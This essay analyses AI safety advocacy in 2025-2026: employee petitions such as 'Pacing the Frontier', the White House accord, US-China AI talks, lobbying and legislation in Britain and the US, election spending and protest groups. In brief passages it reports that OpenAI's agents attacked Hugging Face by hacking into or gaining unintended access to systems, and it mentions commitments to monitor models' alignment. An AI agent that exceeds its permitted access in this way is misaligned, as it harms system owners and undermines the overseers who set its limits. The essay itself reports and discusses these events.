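In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement called for no specific action, so Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis could sign it without changing their plans. Within days the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the subject very carefully. The next week he announced a summit, at which 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak had met all three executives before the statement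 came out, so it may only have helped him explain a plan he was already forming.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence, a much stronger demand than its earlier one. No country appears to have adopted such a ban. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed neither of the petitions that would have stopped their work, though they had signed the statement that required nothing of them.

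### What *Pacing the Frontier* asked for

On 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They said society might need more time, but every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

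According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories asked for help with tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some headlines were less careful, such as ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

The statement does not specify what the tools would be. Zvi Mowshowitz collected some suggestions from signatories and others in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to begin by disclosing more about how they train their models and use them internally, because voters and legislators cannot make decisions about work they don't know exists. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start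 with. Tim Fist, a policy researcher, noted how little the letter specifies and suggested that the government first improve its own expertise, monitor frontier development and enforce its controls on chip exports.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, have found that anyone with enough information about how a model's internal calculations were run can repeat them exactly. To check whether a company was keeping to a limit, an inspector could in principle rerun a sample of the work the company said its chips had done. Any difference in the numbers would suggest that the chips had been doing something else. The inspector would still need a way to find chips the company hadn't declared.

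### Who signed it

Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the petition had 1,134 names on the day it appeared. Mowshowitz gave the total as 1,224 the next day, and by 2 August Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, put it at 1,324. The list grew by 90 names in one day and by 100 over the next four, which suggests that most of the people who were easy to persuade signed at the start.

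Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found the company Safe Superintelligence, also signed. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's xAI was missing.

Nearly half of the early signatures came from Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes a tally by the AI researcher Andrew Trask, who counted 546 Anthropic employees among the signatories on the evening of the launch, or 9.8 per cent of the company. The share was 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and Google DeepMind. These percentages are rough because Trask took the size of each workforce from LinkedIn, and the workforce totals presumably include many people who do no AI research. Even so, the shares are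 far below the 90 per cent or more of OpenAI's staff who demanded Altman's return in 2023.

Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI was more guarded. The company said the world might need to pace AI development at some point, and that it hoped to help the US government and others create the means to do so. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when ABC11 carried the story.

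Altman told reporters the day after the launch that OpenAI had also helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. The petition was therefore partly a protest by worried staff and partly a lobbying document that their employers had approved, which helps explain the impressive list of names and the mild request.

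### How a petition can work without forcing anyone

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Philosophers and game theorists call a fact common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

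The difference matters when people want to act only if others will. In the version of the pause game considered here, a company should pause if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will too. Suppose the research chiefs of two companies each want to pause if the other does, and a confidential survey tells each what the other wants. The first chief doesn't know whether the second has seen the results. If she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that he hasn't, and that he will therefore race as a precaution, she is only 40 per cent sure that he will pause. So she races too, although both wanted to pause. If both names had been on the same public petition, each would have known what the other wanted and that the other knew the same about them.

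A petition creates common knowledge only that its signatories support what it says, and people signed *Pacing the Frontier* with very different aims. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A third OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, said he was not in favour of stopping. All three wanted the option of slowing down, but a rival could not tell from their names when, or whether, they would use it. The personal comments that 76 signatories added to the website are more informative about this than the statement.

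A long list of signatories also protects the people on it. Some signatories of the 2024 Right to Warn letter stayed anonymous. Two years later, a junior researcher who signed below her own chief scientist had much less to fear. Officials may get similar protection. One reader who sometimes speaks to policymakers told Mowshowitz that these officials know they can't judge for themselves what is important in AI, so a credible public statement helps them justify doing more.

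Reporters and legislators can also ask everyone about the same text and compare the answers. CNN did this with the four largest companies and reported that Google did not respond. The one-sentence statement of 2023 was short enough for Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to quote in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September.

### The White House accord

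One week after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, US officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. The meeting was probably part of the government work on monitoring new models that the signatories had described as "already underway", rather than a response to the petition. Mowshowitz thinks they included the phrase so that the White House would see their request as a continuation of its own policy.

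Donald Trump had little interest in slowing AI. In late September he said that the United States would not put on the brakes. A few days later, on 29 September, he vowed not to "stifle" AI and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology executives. (Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, and that day ordered the government to adopt the term.) Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed for their companies.

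The accord is one page long. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promises to hire an outside auditor and have a committee of independent directors make sure that problems are fixed. The signatories allow that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

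Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it has no penalties and doesn't settle who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The agreement has had at least one practical use, since OpenAI cited it when admitting outside assessors in November.

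There is little reason to credit the petition with any of this. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. Its contents fit that explanation, because the companies promise controls to stop their models from hacking or gaining access to systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face. The accord contains no commitment on the speed of AI development and no international effort, the petition's two subjects. Altman's talks with officials may have had some influence, but he didn't say when they took place or what came of them.

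The petition's influence on the companies is easier to see. Anthropic and OpenAI both responded to it directly. Six weeks later Amodei borrowed its language for his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman soon used the same phrase. Many people had heard "pause" as a demand to shut the industry down, so a milder word that rival executives were willing to use in public was a small achievement.

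### Talks between the United States and China

The petitioners wanted an international effort, and in September Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI. Before they met at the White House on 24 September, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control during the visit.

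The U.S. and Chinese governments nevertheless agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue met on time.

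The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told the summit the United States opposed global rules that might control or restrain AI. Xi again asked for closer coordination on safety.

The next day the two sides' positions looked closer. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said both presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails". This was a change of tone from Trump, who had spent months arguing that regulation would help China win.

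Little had come of it by the end of the month. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

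These talks came after the petition, but no public evidence links the two. The military understanding builds on a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump also had more recent reasons to sound cautious. His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, voters in both parties had turned against unlimited data centres, and a series of technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director.

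Neither government has agreed to any limit on the speed of AI development. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his government tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. Still, each country would need a way to check that the other was following any joint guardrails, and a method that worked for that might later help enforce a limit on pace.

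### A cheap signature and a weak request

A signature is weak evidence of commitment, but it takes so little time that even a tiny effect could justify it. Suppose, generously, that *Pacing the Frontier* raised the chance of a binding international limit by one in a thousand, and that such a limit would save 8 million lives in expectation, as in the earlier example. If there were no risk of backfiring, the petition would save an expected 8,000 lives, or an average of about six for each of its 1,324 signatures. Pachocki's signature probably contributed far more than the thousandth engineer's, and the organisers, who had to agree on a text and find the first signatories, may have contributed more than either.

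Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks the text was too timid. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he objects to the opening claim that AI could help create a better future but that this "is not guaranteed". He says experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is nearer 2 per cent or 90 per cent, and that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed in the same way about its chance of collapsing. He also complains that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or machines that replace humanity. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

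Mowshowitz prefers Soares's version, but he believes that the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away and that the ambiguity was deliberate. The earlier petitions are evidence for his view, since company leaders avoided the ones with strong demands. But if people sign because each can read the text in their own way, officials can satisfy it with something equally vague. Trump could point to his dialogue with China as an international effort without discussing pace. A petition that asked for a specific measure, such as inspections of large data centres by a certain date, would have been harder to satisfy with talk, though it would surely have attracted fewer chief scientists.

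### Signing while continuing to build

Amodei and the chief scientists signed a statement about the danger of moving too fast, then went back to work on more powerful models. This is consistent with the reason they gave, that none of them could slow down alone, even though it looks hypocritical. A factory owner can sincerely support a law against polluting a river while still polluting it, if he would otherwise lose all his business to dirtier factories.

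The excuse applies to less than it first seems to, because OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training on their own that summer. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved. Antitrust law limits what they may agree with each other, but each company can publish its own conditions for slowing down, invite inspectors and pay for research on verification.

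The executives are better judged by whether they support particular laws that would bind them. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei has since proposed five elements as a minimum for AI legislation and says he opposes a broad override of state laws. But Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden several state laws. Employees who signed alongside him are well placed to ask whether the company's policy is his stated position or the draft bill.

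### Whether limits would protect the largest companies

Some critics suspect that big AI companies ask for regulation because it would keep smaller ones out. A company worth a trillion dollars can easily hire auditors and lawyers, but a start-up may not be able to. The August meeting at the White House gave these critics some grounds for suspicion, because the large companies attended and Nolan reported that smaller AI labs were unhappy about being left with rules they could not see.

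A limit on pace could be designed to avoid much of this. If it applied only to the largest training runs, or only to systems that automate AI research, it would hold back the leaders first and most start-ups would never reach it. Fist wants any measures to focus on frontier development and on serious, irreversible harm, without putting safety-minded companies at a disadvantage. But even a well-designed limit might preserve the current ranking by making it harder for companies that are behind to catch up. People who think the race could end in extinction may accept that, but they should acknowledge that the leading companies would benefit.

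In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes taking the decision away from AI companies and giving it to a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. The assembly's members would have no shares to protect, but they couldn't inspect a data centre in Texas or Guizhou, so the governments that the petitioners addressed would still have to enforce its decisions.

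### Whether governments listen to the people who build a technology

One reader told Mowshowitz that staff letters work when they put pressure on managers, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but that this letter was aimed at a government that did not want to give up control of a military technology. The reader compared the signatories to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little say in what happened to the weapons. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists on the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing terms and giving the country a chance to surrender. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

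Scientists later had more success with a narrower request. In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists calling for an agreement to stop nuclear tests. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned all tests except those underground. The Cuban missile crisis and public fear of fallout probably mattered more, but the petition helped spread the scientific case against testing. The ban also came more than five years after the petition, which may be too slow for AI. Jason Wolfe signed *Pacing the Frontier* because many experts think AI progress could become explosive within two years.

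## Lobbying legislators and backing candidates

Legislators pay most attention to people who can vote for or against them, so a letter to one's own representative may do more than another name on a national petition. Writing one takes ten minutes. A constituent can also telephone, ask for a meeting, which takes an afternoon with preparation, vote in primaries as well as general elections, and give money. In 2026 an American could give up to $3,500 per election to a candidate and unlimited amounts to a super PAC. Foreign citizens without a green card, including many AI researchers, may not donate, but they can still write to legislators and ask for meetings.

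A few informed contacts can matter most while an issue is new, because legislators have no settled position and their parties have not given them one. Their staff may also know very little. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, quotes an American advocate who, in December 2024, met at least five congressional offices that were surprised to hear that whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, an official in a district office asked the same advocate for something explaining what a data centre is.

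### Whether letters and calls change votes

Political scientists have tested whether messages from constituents change legislators' votes by choosing at random which legislators receive them and comparing how the two groups vote. Daniel Bergan ran the first such experiment in New Hampshire, on a bill about smoking in workplaces. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post that reviews this research, reports that about three messages per legislator raised support by 20 percentage points.

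Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, repeated the test in Michigan with phone calls about an anti-bullying bill. Each legislator in the treated group received 22, 33 or 65 calls, and support rose by about 12 points. The study was too small to show whether 65 calls worked better than 22. Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, reported that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or on how competitive the district was.

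*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports a similar test of professional expertise, with weaker results. Four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Legislators may respond more to evidence that voters care than to information. If so, even a good briefing on AI might not persuade them, although a briefing may have more effect on a subject that legislators have never considered.

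Money also helps people get meetings with policymakers. In another experiment, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. It told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the attendees were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told.

The Michigan result allows a rough estimate of the effect of one call. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a bill will pass or fail by a single vote. Twenty-two calls that make one legislator 12 points more likely to support it then have a 0.24 per cent chance of deciding the outcome, or about 1 in 9,000 for each caller. That is close to the 1 in 10,000 in the earlier worked example, and a phone call is much less work than joining a campaign. But the experiments concerned modest bills that were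 going to a vote. Nobody has run such an experiment on a proposal to stop a major industry, and most such proposals never reach a vote.

### ControlAI in Westminster

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, began asking British parliamentarians for meetings in late 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Its staff explained the risk of extinction from AI, then asked each person to support a public statement that superintelligent AI would endanger national security and that Britain should introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems. Early advisers had told the staff that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

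García Martínez writes that the first ten supporters were the hardest to find. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, one briefing at a time. After that, supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and some people joined without the campaign ever contacting them. This is roughly the pattern expected of a cascade. By May 2026 the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them in Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

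About three full-time staff did this work, in a little over 160 meetings. lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, estimates that nearly half of the legislators who had not already supported the campaign did so after a meeting. Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the article, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. People who agree to a meeting are probably easier to persuade than those who ignore the invitation.

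Emails from the public did much less, at least directly. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000, which lgonza credits with winning five to ten supporters. Spread evenly over the 650 members of the House of Commons, that would be about 15 emails per MP for a gain of around 1 per cent, far below the 12 points in Michigan. Much of the gap may be because signing a warning about extinction is a bigger step than voting for an anti-bullying bill. The emails also made some MPs more willing to accept a briefing.

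ControlAI's campaign compares well with others on speed. Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature law, took five and a half years to win 246 parliamentary supporters. But ControlAI is not known to have changed any law, whereas Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005 and persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, got Britain's Climate Change Act passed within three and a half years.

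Lobbying has got as far as draft legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have let ministers order the shutdown of an AI system or data centre in an emergency. The government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security by displacing or evading human authorities, and it would create criminal offences and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban.

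More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said the bill was not the right approach. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were still exploring narrower measures on national security. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November, but private members' bills rarely become law without the government's help.

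Other parts of Parliament have since asked for less sweeping measures that are more likely to pass. On 18 November a Commons committee called for a new regulator with legal powers to pause high-risk training and block model releases, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Twelve days later Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. He promised to seek an international "Manchester Compact" on safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

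10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and mentions a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. It doesn't mention ControlAI, though the campaign had briefed the prime minister's office before May and familiarised many MPs with the subject, so it may well have helped make the government receptive to the issue. But Burnham asked for transparency and independent checks, not the ban ControlAI wants.

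### Meetings in Congress

ControlAI started later in the United States. lgonza reports that in about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices. ControlAI says it has also helped Americans send over 195,000 messages to elected officials.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) found it much easier to get lawmakers' attention after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Its president, Nate Soares, told Intelligencer that he used to have to fight for it. Lawmakers kept coming into his crowded meeting in Washington that autumn to ask "What do we do?", according to an extract that Mowshowitz quotes. A British parliamentarian had once interrupted a ControlAI briefing with much the same question. A constituent who raises the danger should therefore bring a specific request, such as supporting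 a named bill.

Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, was already worried about extinction. Mowshowitz says Casar got the idea directly from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version the next day. ControlAI advised on the legislation, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

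The Act would ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department had staff and rules, nobody could train or modify a model built with more than about 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Some reckless violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reported that both versions were still in committee in November. They will lapse in January when the new Congress meets. Casar's party will then control the House, but Donald Trump could veto anything it passed.

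Less drastic legislation has wider support. According to an observer quoted by Mowshowitz, every senator present at the Senate hearing on rogue AI seemed to want new legislation and much stricter liability for developers. One senator asked whether Congress should make recursive self-improvement illegal.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

The clearest example of lobbying that eventually produced AI safety laws comes from the states. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. Encode, a youth group, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor the bill.

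Legislators weakened the bill that summer, partly to satisfy Anthropic. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier AI and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign it. He vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it regulated the largest models regardless of how people used them and could give the public a false sense of security.

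The campaign continued after Newsom's veto. He asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 before the bill passed, but the law does protect some whistleblowers, as AI staff had been requesting since 2024.

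New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, a former software engineer, sponsored it in the lower house. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, in force | RAISE as passed | RAISE as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
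| Bars release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Time allowed to report a serious safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days in most cases | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Both governors thus removed the rule that developers would have found most burdensome. The remaining rules mostly require companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. A $1 million fine is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions, but employees, journalists and prosecutors can use the published plans to hold it to account.

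Illinois has since passed a law too. OpenAI switched to supporting stricter rules there, probably in part because of staff discontent, and this is the best evidence that employees influenced one of these laws. In California, their letter did not prevent the veto, and it is hard to tell whether it made Newsom more willing to sign a milder bill a year later. A handful of legislators and organisers who tried again after losing contributed the most.

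### The leaked draft bill and other opposing lobbying

Congress could override these state laws by passing a federal one, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz supported the measure, but the Senate removed it. In June 2026 more than 130 civil society groups wrote to oppose another attempt, according to Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026).

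A citizen who writes against such a bill competes with professional lobbyists. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to a count that García Martínez quotes. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers drafting federal AI bill took industry funded trip to visit tech giants* that an industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin in May 2026 for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google and Nvidia. British ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its supporters in about 15 months, and roughly one with ControlAI, according to lgonza.

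The draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic in the autumn is more troubling in some ways, because the company publicly favours regulation. Wiblin describes other obstacles to stopping a dangerous training run under the draft, besides having to prove an imminent risk to a single court:

- The commerce secretary would have to approve a detailed case personally.
- The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work.
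- The judge would give no special weight to the regulator's opinion.
- Any order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove the whole case again to renew it.

Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a year would clearly count as imminent. The draft would also have barred states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, admit independent evaluators or report incidents. It listed the power to halt a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but a drafting error seems to have left that clause without effect.

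The rewrite that Anthropic promised after the leak would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but treated this as a communication problem. Wiblin thinks the disagreement is about substance. He understands why Anthropic would not want to give wide powers to an administration that has been hostile to it, and suggests letting state attorneys general bring cases to the same court. That would address much of Anthropic's concern without leaving the decision to one federal official.

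The public could object only because somebody leaked the text. Most lobbying over the wording of bills happens in private, so a constituent who writes about the published version may be months too late.

### Election money in 2026

Leading the Future, the super PAC that divided OpenAI's staff, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised support. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push* that it copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, argues that such spending is meant to frighten legislators out of proposing safety laws. If she is right, the spending can work even when the super PAC's candidates lose.

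The Guardrails Alliance, which supports stricter rules for frontier AI companies, had raised about $742,000 by the end of June 2026, compared with $75.8 million for Leading the Future's main super PAC, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Seven OpenAI employees gave the Alliance more than $215,000, equal to 29 per cent of the Alliance's reported total at that point but less than 0.3 per cent of the super PAC's. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000 of this and said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

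Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to a group supporting Alex Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores in the Democratic primary. Groups that favour AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, but he narrowly lost. A $50 donation would have been about one part in 540,000 of the outside spending on that race.

The table shows some other contests, using figures from *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler), *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* (Daily Caller News Foundation) and *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (Fox News).

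| Candidate | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Melissa Bean, Democrat, Illinois | Over $1 million for her from Leading the Future | Won her primary |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her from Public First, a pro-safeguards network tied to Anthropic | Won her primary |
| Laurie Buckhout, Republican, North Carolina | Over $500,000 for her from Leading the Future's network | Won her primary, lost in November |
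| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Over $500,000 for him from Leading the Future's network, over $1 million against him from the Guardrails Alliance | Lost in November |
| Darline Graham, Republican senator, South Carolina | Over $2 million for her from Leading the Future's network | Lost in November |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California | Over $1 million against him from the Guardrails Alliance | Lost in November |

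Leading the Future did better in the primaries than in November, when most of its candidates in close races lost. Dozens of its other candidates won, but it had put most of its money behind people who already looked safe. Democrats did well almost everywhere that night, so the defeats of Buckhout, Flint and Graham are weak evidence about the role of AI. The defeat of Gomez, a sitting Democratic congressman, is more interesting because the national swing to his party can't explain it. In April, Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) had urged him and other Democrats to reject Leading the Future's endorsement, but he could have lost for many other reasons.

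Sherrod Brown, who lost in 2024, won a Senate seat in Ohio, helped by voters' unease about data centres. Manny Rutinel, who had made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign, won a House seat in Colorado. OpenAI employees had donated to Rutinel directly.

### What voters want and how much they care

In the polls taken after Coxon's resignation, most Americans wanted to slow or stop AI, but voters ranked it low among their concerns. In a November exit poll, however, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, the Daily Caller News Foundation reports.

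The two results can be reconciled. People asked directly about one subject tend to say it matters, but when they rank issues, they have to compare it with the cost of living or health care. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as electricity prices. A new member of Congress who won votes by opposing a data centre has good reason to oppose the next one, but not necessarily to limit the training of frontier models.

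Legislators can safely ignore an opinion that most voters hold weakly. They are more careful about a smaller group that will change its vote over a single issue, as opponents of gun control have shown in the United States for decades. A representative can seldom learn from polls how many such voters live in her district. Someone who would choose a candidate mainly on frontier AI should therefore say so when writing to a representative, and name the bill concerned.

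## Street protests against AI companies

People can also protest in the street, where reporters, passers-by and a company's staff can see how many people share their demands. A march takes an afternoon, and foreign citizens who may not donate to an American candidate can join one. Three groups have organised many of the protests over the danger of frontier AI. All three fear human extinction, but they make different demands and disagree about whether protesters should break the law.

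### PauseAI, Stop AI and Stop The AI Race

PauseAI holds lawful protests and wants an international pause. Its British branch has spent three years urging the government to stop companies developing the next generation of AI (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Joseph Miller, the branch's director, says this is easier to ask for than what climate campaigners want, because nobody has to stop using energy. People could keep the AI they already have, but they might miss out on later benefits, such as medical treatments that a better model would help to find.

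Stop AI wants a permanent international ban on AGI and superintelligence, and its members block company doors to demand one. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) compares its methods with those of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil. People worried about AI safety had traditionally worked with laboratories and think tanks, partly because they wanted to be taken seriously. Stop AI is much smaller than the climate groups and, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, consists mostly of a few people who once shared a house in Oakland.

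Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, founded Stop The AI Race. Republic World (2026) reported that in March 2026 the group demanded that company leaders publicly commit to a conditional pause. By November it was asking the United States and China for a treaty banning superintelligence. One protester told the news agency AFP that only a treaty could work, because a company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind, according to Enikos, a Greek news site.

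### The hunger strikes of September 2025

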